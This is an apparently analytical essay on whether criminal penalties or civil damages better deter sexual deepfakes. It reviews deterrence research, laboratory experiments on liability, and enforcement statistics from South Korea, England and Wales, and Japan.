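The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the certainty or severity of what follows. Someone who is arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, and perhaps a job, whatever sentence a court later imposes. For a student like Tom, a visit from the police might be most of the punishment.

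Nagin relies on five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing. In California, a third conviction for a serious crime could bring 25 years or more in prison. People who already had two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two other studies looked at what happens when young people reach the age at which adult courts can sentence them. Criminal records in Florida showed no clear drop in offending at 18. In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood in their state put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. These findings give little reason to expect that the threat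 of adult sentences would stop teenagers from making sexual deepfakes.

The fifth study was a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. The threat of an imminent jail term, even a short one, worked so well that the researchers called it "the miracle of the cells". This suggests that a court could combine damages with prison by ordering money first and keeping a short jail term for people who can pay but refuse. The threat would not help with Tom if he has no money, and the trial concerned unpaid fines, not damages owed to a victim.

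Making deepfakes a crime could still deter people. Nagin concludes that each additional year in prison adds less deterrence than the one before, so introducing a short sentence could matter even if raising it from two years to seven does not. The studies also mostly concern ordinary crime, and a student with a career ahead of him may fear a criminal record more than a man with two felony convictions fears a third. But prison seems a poor way to deter the people it punishes from offending again. Nagin and his co-authors found that, compared with sentences served outside prison, it either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

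### Why speech is different

Over-deterring speech does more harm than over-deterring theft because it can keep true and useful information from the public. *Optimal Liability for Libel* (Bar-Gill and Hamdani, 2002) starts from the fact that a newspaper earns only part of what a true story is worth. Other papers repeat it, readers pass it on, and everyone benefits if it makes officials more honest. But the newspaper pays all the damages if the story is false, so it will publish too little.

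Their example is a tip that a politician is having an affair. The tip has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the story would earn the newspaper $50,000. An investigator can check it for $10,000, or more thoroughly for $20,000. If damages for a false story are below about $116,000, the newspaper publishes without checking. Between that and about $357,000, it pays for a check and publishes only if the investigator confirms the tip. Above that, it drops the story, even though the story is probably true.

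Damages equal to the harm can also be too low. In the example, the politician loses $150,000, and damages of that amount lead the newspaper to choose the cheaper check. But if a true story would be worth $300,000 to the public, the thorough check would be better. Where checking works well, Bar-Gill and Hamdani would set damages equal to the public benefit of a true story rather than the harm. Where it works badly, they would award no damages if the expected benefit exceeds the harm, and otherwise set damages high enough to prevent publication. They accept that this would be difficult to turn into practical rules, and it is hard to see how a judge would put a figure on the public value of knowing about an affair.

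The model describes an honest publisher who isn't sure of the facts. Tom knows his picture is fake, so deterring him suppresses no true story. The danger is in deterring an editor who receives a leaked video of a minister taking a bribe and can't tell whether it is AI-generated. She would serve any prison sentence herself, while most of the benefit of exposing a real bribe would go to other people.

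Multiplying damages to make up for fakers who escape could also discourage the editor from publishing. Suppose lawmakers decide that only 2 per cent of fakers pay and set damages at 50 times the harm for everyone who publishes a false video. Tom still can't pay. But the editor is easy to catch because her name is on her newspaper, and if she is wrong about a video that does $150,000 of harm, she owes $7.5 million. Limiting the heaviest sanctions to people who knew the material was fake would reduce this risk, if courts could tell who knew.

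Arbel and Mungan (2023), in *Defamation with Bayesian Audiences*, find that because courts make mistakes, moderate defamation law is often better than very strict or very lax law. Listeners also have more reason to believe a speaker if they know he can be held liable for lying. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, call this a "warming effect" and argue that liability could increase the quality and quantity of speech. But they warn that law more favourable to claimants can make the harm to victims worse. With deepfakes, for example, strict punishment could lead viewers to trust videos, so that a fake from somebody beyond the law's reach does more damage.

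### The case for each route

Brent Yamashita, an American lawyer, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Deepfakes Are Hard to Punish* (2025) that only a criminal law can deter enough. Victims often don't know whom to sue, and money does little to repair a ruined reputation. A court order against the first person to post a fake does not stop others from sharing it. A civil trial takes place at least 18 months after the complaint, when people have lost interest in the fake. Yamashita would make it a federal crime to knowingly spread a fake of a real person's image or voice with neither consent nor a disclaimer.

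The theory supports this argument where offenders have no money to lose. But several of Yamashita's objections concern how well a lawsuit repairs the harm, not whether the prospect of one deters. Prosecutors also have to find the culprit, and criminal trials can be slow. The proposal would cover an unlabelled satirical video as well as a malicious one, so it would put more lawful speech at risk than an offence limited to sexual deepfakes.

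Szemok-Uto argued the opposite to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. The criminal standard of proof limits how many people a court can convict, and enforcing a criminal ban takes resources. Civil claims have a lower standard of proof, so they could reach more people and provide "at least some kind of disincentivization". This is an argument about *p* in the formula. A smaller sanction can deter better than a larger one if enough additional offenders face it. But civil courts will also mistakenly find against more innocent people, which is a particular concern when the defendant is a publisher.

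The standard of proof matters less when nobody knows who made the fake, because the police may be able to identify more fakers than victims can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that victims and police can each identify one anonymous faker in 20, and that everyone identified goes to court. If civil courts find 90 per cent of them liable and criminal courts convict 60 per cent, the overall chance of a sanction is 4.5 per cent by the civil route and 3 per cent by the criminal one. If the police use their powers to identify one in ten instead, the chance of conviction rises to 6 per cent, which is higher than the chance of civil liability. A company whose identity is known from the start faces a 90 per cent chance of civil liability and a 60 per cent chance of conviction, and it can pay damages.

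## Do people in experiments respond to the threat of being sued?

The economic theory assumes that people weigh the prospect of paying damages much as they would a fine. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, tested this on more than 700 first-year law students. The threat of a criminal penalty greatly reduced the students' stated willingness to do things that might injure others, but the threat of a lawsuit made no significant difference. In experiments with real money, damages do change behaviour, although the effect depends on their size and likelihood.

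### The survey of law students

The students rated how likely they were to do various risky things, such as letting house guests use a boat without life jackets. The researchers randomly gave each student one of four surveys, which described the same activities under different legal rules. In one version, students would face no legal consequences. In another, they faced a possible criminal fine, described as significant, but no lawsuits. In a third, there were no "laws or rules against" the activity, but someone might sue them and they might have to pay for any injury. The last version left out the law, so students had to rely on what they already believed about it.

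Students who faced a possible lawsuit were about as willing to take the risks as students who faced no legal consequences. Students who faced a fine were less willing, an effect Cardi and colleagues describe as large and statistically significant.

The criminal penalty in the survey was a fine, so both threats were financial, and the results don't show how students would respond to the threat of prison. The students' lack of money doesn't easily explain the result, since someone who can't pay damages can't pay a large fine either. They may have feared the disgrace of committing a crime more than the payment.

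The survey's wording may also explain the result. The law professor John Goldberg argues in *Against the Law?* (2013), a review for the website Jotwell, that students could have read the third version as permission to take the risk if they were prepared to pay for any harm. Real tort law treats carelessly injuring someone as a wrong, even when it isn't a crime. The objection is serious because students who read about a criminal fine would have understood that the activity was forbidden, so the survey may have compared forbidding an activity with charging for the harm it causes.

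It also didn't specify how large or how likely the payments would be. Students would owe damages only if somebody got hurt, so those who expected their guests to return safely had little reason to worry about a lawsuit. Someone who posts a fake nude can't reason the same way, because the posting itself usually causes the harm.

An earlier vignette study by Feldman and Teichman (2008) is consistent with the law student survey. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports that participants in the earlier study were more willing to produce a harmful fertiliser if any payment would go to the injured party than if it would go to the state. Feldman and Teichman suggested that people may see compensation as the price of doing harm. But both studies asked people to predict their own behaviour, and people may act differently when they have something to lose.

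### Damages with real money

*Unpacking Negligence Liability* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2016) tested the effect of being told an act is wrong separately from the effect of having to pay for it. One participant chose how much to invest in a risky activity that could cost a passive participant money. According to Mark Geistfeld's 2016 review for Jotwell, 86 per cent chose the level that earned them the most when there was no rule. The share fell to 65 per cent when the instructions stated a lower, socially desirable level, and to 58 per cent when people who exceeded that level and caused a loss had a 50 per cent chance of an audit that would blame them. It fell to 33 per cent when the audit also made them compensate the victim.

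Geistfeld doubts that the first drop shows respect for the law. The profit and loss calculations were complicated, and the first instructions singled out only the level of investment that would earn the participant the most. People may have treated the choice as an investment problem until the later instructions mentioned society. They also made the first choice expecting only one round, then learned there would be 50 more. These problems matter less for the last drop, of 25 percentage points, which came from adding damages to a rule participants already knew about. If the law student survey had described the risky activities as wrongs, the threat of a lawsuit might have had more effect.

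A liability rule may influence even people who do not expect it to cost them much. In an experiment reported in *Law and Norms*, by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, participants could earn money by choosing actions that might cause others losses. Under a liability rule, they gave more weight to those losses, even where enforcement was too weak to make the harmful choice unprofitable.

Another experiment, *Assuring Civil Damages Adequately Deter* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2014), varied the size and likelihood of damages in a public good game, in which each member of a group can keep their money or contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Contributions in such games tend to fall over time as people take advantage of others' generosity. In each round, a random draw decided whether one member could claim damages from another after contributions fell short. When damages covered only the claimant's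 own loss, contributions still fell, but more slowly. Contributions stayed stable under treble damages (three times the loss) or damages covering the whole group's loss, as in a class action, provided that the chance of having to pay was high enough. The results were similar when claimants could make the other player forfeit money but did not receive it themselves, much like reporting someone to the authorities.

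If Anna sues Tom only for her own loss, her case resembles the weakest version of that experiment. The stronger versions are closer to a group of victims suing one website, or to an award of punitive damages. The experiment's results fit the economic formula.

Damages can fail to deter harm when many people share the liability, which matters for a fake that dozens of people repost. Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021), in *Incentivized Torts*, give an example in which a harmless activity earns each person $24 and a harmful one earns $35 but costs a victim $24. Someone who does the harm alone and compensates the victim keeps $11. Two people who split the compensation keep $23 each, which is less than the harmless activity would earn them, but three keep $27 each, which is more.

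Dillbary and his co-authors tested this pattern with more than 200 participants. In the version without a story about polluting factories, very few were willing to do the harm alone or with one other person, but 92 per cent were willing if two others joined in. With two or three others, people were more willing when they had to compensate the victim than when they owed nothing. Participants also thought the harmful activity fairer as more people joined it. Compensation may have eased their consciences because it fully restored the victim's money. Damages cannot fully undo the humiliation of a sexual deepfake. If a court divided Anna's damages among 30 people who reposted the picture, each might consider their share small. Letting her collect the full amount from any one of them would partly solve this problem, because nobody could count on paying only a small share.

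Evidence from outside the laboratory does not settle whether damages deter. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) assessed reviews of research on subjects such as medical malpractice and car accidents, and found conclusive evidence in only one area, the liability of company directors to shareholders. On malpractice, six of eight studies found no link between limits on some kinds of damages and the quality of care. Insurance often pays when a doctor or driver is liable, so damages might deter an uninsured student with some savings even if they do not deter doctors and drivers.

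### Fines and damages of the same size

Baumann and colleagues tested whether it matters who receives the money an injurer pays. In their laboratory in Bonn, 154 participants acted as potential injurers. Each received 750 points and could spend some of them on preventing an accident that would take 300 points from another participant. Spending nothing made the accident certain, while spending the maximum of 240 points reduced its probability to 20 per cent. If an accident happened, the injurer paid nothing, 270 points to the victim, or a 270-point fine that went to a charity, depending on the treatment.

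Injurers spent an average of 49 points on prevention when they would owe nothing, 99 when they faced the fine and 125 when they faced damages. A person who cared only about their own earnings would have spent nothing in the first case and 45 in the other two. So the participants cared about the victim even without liability, and both the fine and damages made them more careful.

The advantage of damages disappeared in two follow-up experiments. When the fine went into the experimenters' budget, injurers spent an average of 125 points under the fine and 118 under damages. When all participants shared the fine revenue, the averages were 116 and 106. Neither difference was statistically significant. People seem to have taken less care in the main experiment because an accident would at least benefit a charity.

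This suggests that a civil penalty paid to the government, like the one in the Rotondo case, should deter about as much as damages of the same size and likelihood. Promising the money to a victims' charity might even weaken the deterrent slightly. But the instructions called the participants "Person A" and "Person B" and described no crime, so the experiment could not measure any shame attached to a criminal fine.

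The shame of being fined may matter more when someone does wrong deliberately. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmet, Gerhards and Weber (2022) in which people could lie to another participant for profit. Fines and compensation deterred lying equally well when people played once, but over four further rounds the fine seemed to deter it more. Baumann and colleagues suggest that a fine may express disapproval of an act that plainly breaks a social norm. Posting a deepfake as genuine is closer to lying than to causing an accident, which is some reason to expect fines to deter it better than damages of the same size.

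### Punishment without payment

In Becker's theory, any punishment is equivalent to the sum a person would pay to avoid it. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) tested this with 146 participants in Vienna in *Hard labor in the lab*. Each participant moved 96 on-screen sliders to the exact middle of their lines, then stated how much they would pay to avoid doing it again. The average was 1.66 euros. They could then take up to 5 euros from another participant. As punishment, some faced a fine roughly equal to the amount they had stated, and others faced repeating the slider task.

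The experimenters also varied the chances of punishment for thieves and for people who took nothing. A lenient procedure punished 50 per cent of thieves and 10 per cent of innocent people. A severe one punished 90 per cent of thieves and 50 per cent of innocent people. The table gives the share of participants who stole.

| Punishment | No threat | Lenient procedure | Severe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
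| Fine | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| Tedious work | 75% | 63% | 49% |

The two groups differed before anyone threatened them, so comparing each person with their own first choice is fairer. Under the severe procedure, the threat of work stopped 30 per cent of participants from stealing after they had stolen without a threat. The other three combinations of penalty and procedure stopped 16 to 17 per cent. Rizzolli and Tremewan think that work and severity together convey stronger condemnation, though the statistical evidence that work deterred theft better than an equivalent fine under the severe procedure is weak.

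Under the lenient procedure, which is closer to how criminal courts are supposed to operate, work and fines deterred about equally well. A court that punished half of all innocent people would be unacceptable, and it would also deter editors from publishing genuine videos.

The fine also deterred no better when the thieves' chance of punishment rose from 50 to 90 per cent. This makes sense because the risk for innocent people rose by the same 40 points, so stealing raised a person's risk of punishment by as much as before. Similarly, a lower standard of proof may catch more people who make deepfakes, but it deters them more only if the risk to innocent people rises by less.

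The people who still stole took more when they faced punishment. Under the severe procedure with work, every thief took the full 5 euros, compared with an average of 4.14 euros among those who stole without a threat. The punishment was the same whatever they took, so they had no reason to take less, as Shavell's argument about marginal deterrence predicts.

### What people have to know and believe

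The experimenters told participants about the sanctions, and in several studies gave them the odds as well. Outside a laboratory, people may not know that a law exists or may think it doesn't cover what they are doing. To be deterred, they also have to believe they are likely to be caught. Tyler distinguishes the actual risk of punishment from the perceived risk, which is often very different and has more influence on behaviour.

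A perceived risk may have little or no effect until it reaches around 30 per cent, according to Tyler, who cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster. If that is right, raising the perceived risk from 2 to 6 per cent might achieve almost nothing, although it would triple the expected penalty in the economic formula. A law can still work if people overestimate the risk. In Tyler's example, drunken driving fell after a publicised crackdown but returned to its former level as the public realised that the real risk was low. Publicity about a new deepfake law could have a similarly brief effect unless enforcement follows. According to *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a study based on interviews with makers and victims, people can make such images largely without facing or perceiving any threat of consequences.

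Even when people believe they could be punished, the effect on their behaviour is usually modest. In a study of drug laws that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Moral values and the belief that an authority deserves obedience often matter more. Tyler warns that sanctions can weaken these motives, for example when people start to see a fine as a price. Goldberg raises a similar concern about the law student survey, but Tyler's applies to criminal fines as well as damages.

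Reminding people of the law just before they act can change what they do. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, set up a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. They randomly assigned 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter the site to see a warning or no warning. Of those who saw no warning, 60 per cent went on to try to access the site, compared with 43 per cent of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, and 38 per cent of those who also saw an animation.

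This experiment is closer to the case of sexual deepfakes than the laboratory games are, because the men thought they were dealing with a real site. But Prichard and colleagues measured attempts to enter the site, not uploads, and some of the men who left may have gone elsewhere. The warning may have made the men think about the harm as well as the law. It mentioned only illegality, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a warning about lawsuits would work as well. Still, a nudification tool could display such a warning at little cost, if its owner had a reason to.

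### From the laboratory to deepfakes

The students in these experiments are reasonable stand-ins for Tom, who is also a student, but poor ones for an anonymous seller of celebrity fakes or a political operative abroad. Law students may also fear a criminal record more than most people because it could keep them out of their profession, so the survey may overstate how well a criminal fine would deter others.

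Most of the harms studied were accidents or small financial losses, and none of the main experiments measured damage to reputation. In the Bonn experiment, people spent money to protect a stranger even when the law required nothing of them. Concern for the victim would not restrain someone who makes a fake to humiliate an ex-partner, because he wants the victim to suffer. Damages worked well when participants faced a 50 per cent chance of an audit, but an anonymous user is likely to face a far lower risk.

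Tyler concludes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary, but not for expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. The threat of a sanction should therefore affect people who sell deepfakes more than people who make a single picture in anger. The review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* reports that research on makers' motives is still at an early stage, so it is unclear how many fit each description.

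No published experiment appears to have varied the legal consequences of making or sharing a deepfake, and the nearest studies tested other things. In *Gender Split in Victim Harm & Penalties from Nonconsensual Image Sharing*, 290 people read about someone sharing nude images without consent and judged which penalties were appropriate. Their answers indicate what punishment the public would support, but not whether it would deter anyone. In *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* (2024), 525 people said whether they would share a deepfake video, some after seeing a prompt about accuracy. The prompt made people less willing to share a false headline but had no significant effect on their willingness to share the deepfake. Participants were also about twice as likely to share almost any kind of content privately as publicly, and the police and the person depicted are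 less likely to discover a fake shared privately.

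## Have tougher criminal laws reduced the harm?

No experiment has tested different penalties for deepfakes, but several governments have changed theirs. In October 2024 South Korea raised the penalties for sexual deepfakes and made watching them a crime. The number of such videos reaching its media regulator fell by almost a third in 2025, which is the best sign so far that a tougher criminal law can reduce the harm. But the number rose again, and in the first eight months of 2026 the monthly average was higher than in 2024.

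### South Korea's 2024 amendment

South Korea already punished sexual deepfakes with up to five years in prison, but making one was a crime only if the maker meant to distribute it. In August 2024 it emerged that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing fake sexual images of people they knew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August, and parliament amended the law a month later. Since 16 October 2024 it has been a crime to make a sexual deepfake even for private use, and the maximum sentence for making or distributing one has been seven years. The amendment also created the offence Bailie describes, possessing or watching a sexual deepfake, which carries up to three years in prison.

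In theory, some of these changes should deter more than others. If Nagin is right about longer sentences, the increase from five years to seven probably matters little. Private makers and viewers went from no penalty to a possible prison term, which is a much larger change. Punishing viewers could also take customers away from people who sell deepfakes. Viewers are hard to trace, but police can sometimes find them through a seller. In 2024, police in southern Gyeonggi province caught two people who ran a Telegram channel selling sexual deepfakes and then booked 24 of the buyers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*.

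Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. A student who made more than 1,100 explicit deepfakes of colleagues received 18 months, about a fifth of the seven years that the law allows for a single fake (Park, 2026, *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*).

### What the police counted

Korean police publish the total number of suspects they catch and, separately, the much smaller number they hold in custody. English-language reports often call both groups "arrested", which may explain some figures that seem to conflict. The Star's *South Korean police to invest millions to prevent deepfakes* (2024) reported that police had arrested and prosecuted only 16 people for 793 deepfake crimes between 2021 and July 2024. But The Asia Business Daily's *Rapid Increase in Deepfake Sexual Crimes* gives 178 suspects for the first seven months of 2024. Both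 figures can be right if the 16 were the people held in custody.

Three later totals count suspects in the same broad sense. Seol (설), in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*, reports 963 suspects from the start of the crackdown to the end of March 2025, of whom police detained 59. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) gives 1,438 for the year to October 2025. The police announced 419 suspects and 17 detentions for January to July 2026, according to Jo (조, 2026) in *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속* ("Police catch 419 and detain 17 using 'deepfake detection' technology").

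| Period | Deepfake suspects | Suspects per month | Share who were teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2024 | 178 | 25 | 74% |
| 28 August 2024–31 March 2025 | 963 | 136 | 69% |
| November 2024–October 2025 | 1,438 | 120 | 62% |
| January–July 2026 | 419 | 60 | – |

The second and third periods share five months, so adding their totals would count some people twice.

News reports often give 1,553 as the deepfake total for the year to October 2025. This is the number of reported cases, not suspects, and it excludes 274 cases of deepfakes that showed children, which the police classed as child sexual exploitation material. With those included, people reported 1,827 cases and the police solved 1,462.

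The share of teenagers also depends on which offences a report counts. Teenagers made up 47.6 per cent of the 3,557 people caught for all online sex crimes that year, a total that includes secret filming and child abuse material. For deepfakes alone, The Korea Herald puts the share at 61.8 per cent, or 895 people. The later figure of 46.9 per cent, from the crackdown that began in November 2025, again covers all online sex crimes, so it does not show that the teenage share of deepfake cases has fallen.

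Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects did fall, however. By the early weeks of the crackdown, police had caught 387 people that year, of whom 324 (84 per cent) were teenagers. Between the second and third periods in the table, the number of teenage suspects fell from about 94 a month to 75, while adults rose from about 41 to 45. This could be because publicity and lessons in schools put some teenagers off, or because police started with schools, where victims could name the culprit, and then moved on to other cases. The new offences of possession and viewing may also have brought in older suspects.

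The apparent halving of suspects in 2026 is harder to interpret. The police credited the arrests to detection software, so the 419 may include only cases in which officers used it. A comparison with other online sex crimes gives some reason to suspect this. Jang (장, 2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, reports that police caught 1,506 people for all such crimes in the six months from 17 November 2025. That is about 251 a month, only 15 per cent fewer than in the previous crackdown. If both counts are complete, deepfakes fell from 40 per cent of suspects to about 24 per cent within a year, even though the tools for making them were getting better and cheaper.

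### Why arrests do not measure deterrence

Even a perfectly consistent series of arrests would be a poor measure of deterrence. If each case has one suspect, the number of people the police catch is

offences × share reported × share solved

The number of arrests depends on how many offences people commit, what share of them victims report and what share of reported cases police solve. A deterrent reduces only the first, while a crackdown is meant to raise the other two. Suppose, with invented figures, that people make 10,000 sexual deepfakes a year, victims report 3 per cent and police solve half of the reported cases, arresting 150 people. A new law then deters a fifth of the offences, but publicity raises reporting to 15 per cent and extra staff help police solve 80 per cent of reported cases. Arrests rise more than sixfold, to 960, even though people commit 2,000 fewer offences.

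Reporting in South Korea did jump in this way, from 1.85 deepfake sex crimes a day before the crackdown to 12.66 a day in the four weeks after it began. The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024) reported that 367 of the year's 812 reports came in those weeks. The increase probably came from victims learning that images of them might exist and that the police would take a complaint seriously, rather than from a sevenfold rise in offending.

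Reports peaked at 17.57 a day. By the end of October the police said active arrests had slowed the crime, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. But reports would also have fallen once victims of old offences had come forward. Reports averaged about five a day over the year to October 2025, well below the peak but more than twice the level before the scandal.

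The police also became better at solving cases. They had solved 49 per cent of the cases reported in the first seven months of 2024, and 80 per cent in the year to October 2025. Part of the difference may come from timing, because officers had had little time to work on the most recent cases in the 2024 figure. Since June 2025 police have also been able to investigate undercover when the victim is an adult. Kim (2026) reports in *Police deploy an AI detection program to tackle sexual exploitation materials* that new software cut the time needed for an investigation from 320 hours to three. If the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, these changes could deter more people than the longer sentences do.

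The amendment also changed which acts the police counted as offences. A man who kept a deepfake of a colleague on his laptop may have committed no offence in September 2024, but by November he could have been a suspect. The police attributed the rise in arrests partly to the wider law and partly to AI tools that made deepfakes easier to produce.

A fall in arrests is just as ambiguous. People may have stopped making deepfakes or moved to services that the police find harder to trace. Victims may also have stopped reporting, or officers may have had other priorities.

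### Did the number of videos fall?

The regulator's figures are a better guide because they count material rather than suspects. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports how many deepfake sex videos the Korea Communications Standards Commission received for review.

| Year | Videos | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 159 |
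| 2022 | 3,574 | 298 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 1,926 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,317 |
| 2026, to August | 17,378 | 2,172 |

The newspaper puts the 2026 figure nearly 9.9 per cent above the 2025 total, but the 2026 figure covers only eight months. The monthly average rose by 65 per cent.

The fall in 2025 came in the first full year of the new law, after three years in which the number had roughly doubled or more each year. If the law deterred people, the rebound suggests the effect was brief, as with the drunken driving crackdown that Tyler describes. People may have overestimated the risk while the scandal was in the news and then noticed that few people around them got caught. But the number of videos sent for review depends on how hard people look for them as well as on how many exist. The outcry of 2024 probably raised that year's figure, so offending may have fallen by less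 than a third in 2025, or not at all.

The rebound doesn't prove that the law failed either. Making a convincing fake took far less skill in 2026 than in 2024, and the number of videos might have been even higher without the amendment. South Korea changed the law everywhere on the same day, so no region kept the old rules for comparison. One offender can also produce thousands of files, so the number of videos may not rise and fall with the number of offenders or victims. An anonymous annual survey asking students whether they had made a sexual deepfake or found one of themselves would be more informative than either set of official figures.

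The drop in suspects in 2026 is weak evidence that tougher criminal laws have reduced the harm. The police reported half as many suspects a month as in the year to October 2025, but the regulator received many more videos a month than it had in 2025.

The police are limited because companies abroad hold much of the evidence. They sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. A response doesn't necessarily identify anyone, so the share of requests that led to a suspect may be lower. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police obtain electronic evidence from other countries. The Council of Europe invited South Korea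 to join in 2023. Joining would raise the probability of punishment in the expected-sanction formula, which longer sentences cannot do.

### England's creation offence

England and Wales took a similar step later, with much lighter penalties. The offence of creating a fake came into force on 6 February 2026, according to the online safety charity SWGfL, and asking someone else to create one is also a crime. The image has to look like a photograph or film, so a cartoon would not count.

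The request is an offence even if nobody acts on it, as the law firm Kangs Solicitors explains. If Tom posts Anna's photograph on a forum and asks other users to digitally undress her, he can be guilty even if nobody replies. A reasonable excuse would be a defence. A court can impose a fine or a short prison term, and it can also confiscate the image and the device that holds it. Confiscation affects even people with no savings, and a student may worry more about losing a laptop than about damages he could never pay.

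The offence is hard to enforce mainly because victims may never find out that an image exists. If Tom makes the picture and shows it to nobody, Anna won't know to report it. Police may find such images only when they search a device for another reason, such as a complaint that the owner has shared one.

The earliest results reflect this difficulty, or the short time since the law began. In answer to a freedom of information request, West Midlands Police listed no offences of creating or requesting a fake up to 28 February 2026. The offence was then little more than three weeks old, so the absence of cases is almost no evidence about deterrence. On 25 February, police chiefs opened an online reporting service for intimate image abuse, including fakes (NPCC, *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*, 2026). Recorded offences may therefore rise as victims learn about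 it, even if the number of fakes does not.

The new creation offence should at least produce better statistics. In *Intimate Image Abuse*, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) told parliament that the government does not centrally hold information on whether recorded intimate image offences involve deepfakes. The creation offence applies only to fakes, so every case recorded under it will involve a fake image. Figures for sharing offences will still combine real and fake images.

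### How often English police bring charges

Refuge (2026), a domestic abuse charity, asked all 43 police forces in England and Wales for their records on the sharing of intimate images and threats to share them. The 25 forces whose figures it could use had recorded 21,905 of these offences between July 2021 and February 2026. Only 1,047 (4.8 per cent) led to a charge or a court summons. The figures leave out London's Metropolitan Police, the largest force in the country. They also mostly concern real photographs, often ones that a former partner had kept, because the main offence did not expressly cover altered images until January 2024.

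The charge rate fell as the law grew broader. In the year to June 2022 the forces recorded 4,058 offences and charged 236 people. Three years later they recorded 5,151 and charged 233. The rise in recorded offences has the same weakness as the Korean arrests. For instance, forces did not have to record threats to share as a separate offence until 31 January 2024, so part of the steep rise since then comes from better record-keeping.

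In most cases (12,265, or 56 per cent), the English police identified a suspect but brought no charge. Adding the 4.8 per cent of cases that led to a charge, they identified a suspect in at least 61 per cent of recorded cases. Leaving aside cases that ended in other ways or were still open, they charged only about 8 per cent of the suspects they had identified. South Korea's 80 per cent counts suspects the police have caught, whether or not a prosecutor charges them, so it is fairer to compare it with England's 61 per cent than with the 4.8 per cent.

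In 6,848 of the 12,265 cases, the victim did not support the investigation or withdrew from it. Fflur Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, which sets out Refuge's data in full, gives several reasons. Some women fear that their former partner will retaliate, and others do not want a series of officers to look at the pictures. Some report that officers blamed them for having shared the pictures. Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026) adds that a man who controls his partner may threaten to share the pictures further to make her drop the case. A victim of a deepfake may never have shared an intimate picture with anyone, so officers have less excuse to blame her, but she may still dread having strangers examine the fake.

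In the other 5,417 cases, the victim supported the investigation but the police thought the evidence was too weak. Refuge's staff say that officers can be slow to seize a suspect's phone and sometimes invite him to a voluntary interview first, which gives him time to delete evidence. They have seen police take the victim's phone instead. Women who sought a charity's help may have had worse experiences than most, but the number of cases that fail for lack of evidence comes from police records.

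Charge rates also vary under the same law. Cheshire police charged 10.4 per cent of the offences they recorded, and Devon and Cornwall police 3.0 per cent. Part of the gap may reflect what each force chooses to record. If police practice explains the rest, Devon and Cornwall could raise its charge rate without any change in the law. Researchers could also study deterrence in a way that isn't possible in South Korea, by surveying people in areas with high and low charge rates and comparing how many have been victims.

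The West Midlands force, which Refuge left out of its totals, provides a more detailed breakdown. In the year to June 2025 it recorded 904 offences of sharing or threatening to share and brought 20 charges, a rate of 2.2 per cent. In 44 per cent of cases it had a suspect but the victim did not support further action. In 21 per cent it had a suspect and the victim's support but too little evidence, and in about a quarter it identified no suspect.

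That last share is probably higher for deepfakes, because someone who has never met the victim can make one from a public photograph. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reported that police had struggled to identify suspects in several cases involving images made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

When prosecutors do succeed, the sentence can be severe. *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images*, a report by the barristers' chambers 2KBW, describes a man called Orchard who posted altered pictures of women he knew, included personal details of one of them, and encouraged other users to harass her. In July 2026 a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison for three counts of sharing and one of encouraging a crime. The offences dated from 2023 and 2024, so at least 18 months passed between the last of them and his sentence.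 If speed matters more than severity, as Tyler believes, the delay weakens the deterrent.

A would-be offender's risk of being prosecuted and convicted is below 4.8 per cent, because many victims never go to the police and some of the people charged are acquitted. The risk is probably even lower for someone who makes fakes in private. Helping more victims stay with a case until it reaches court would increase the risk of conviction, whereas raising the maximum for creating a fake from six months to two years would only lengthen a sentence that few offenders face.

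### Japan's penalties for insult

The Korean and English reforms concern sexual images, but Japan has toughened a more general law on abusive speech. In 2020 Hana Kimura, a professional wrestler who had appeared in a reality television programme, died by suicide after a flood of online abuse. Two men who had sent her abuse were each fined 9,000 yen, less than 100 dollars. The maximum penalty for criminal insult was then less than 30 days' detention or a fine of less than 10,000 yen. In July 2022 Japan raised it to a year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen.

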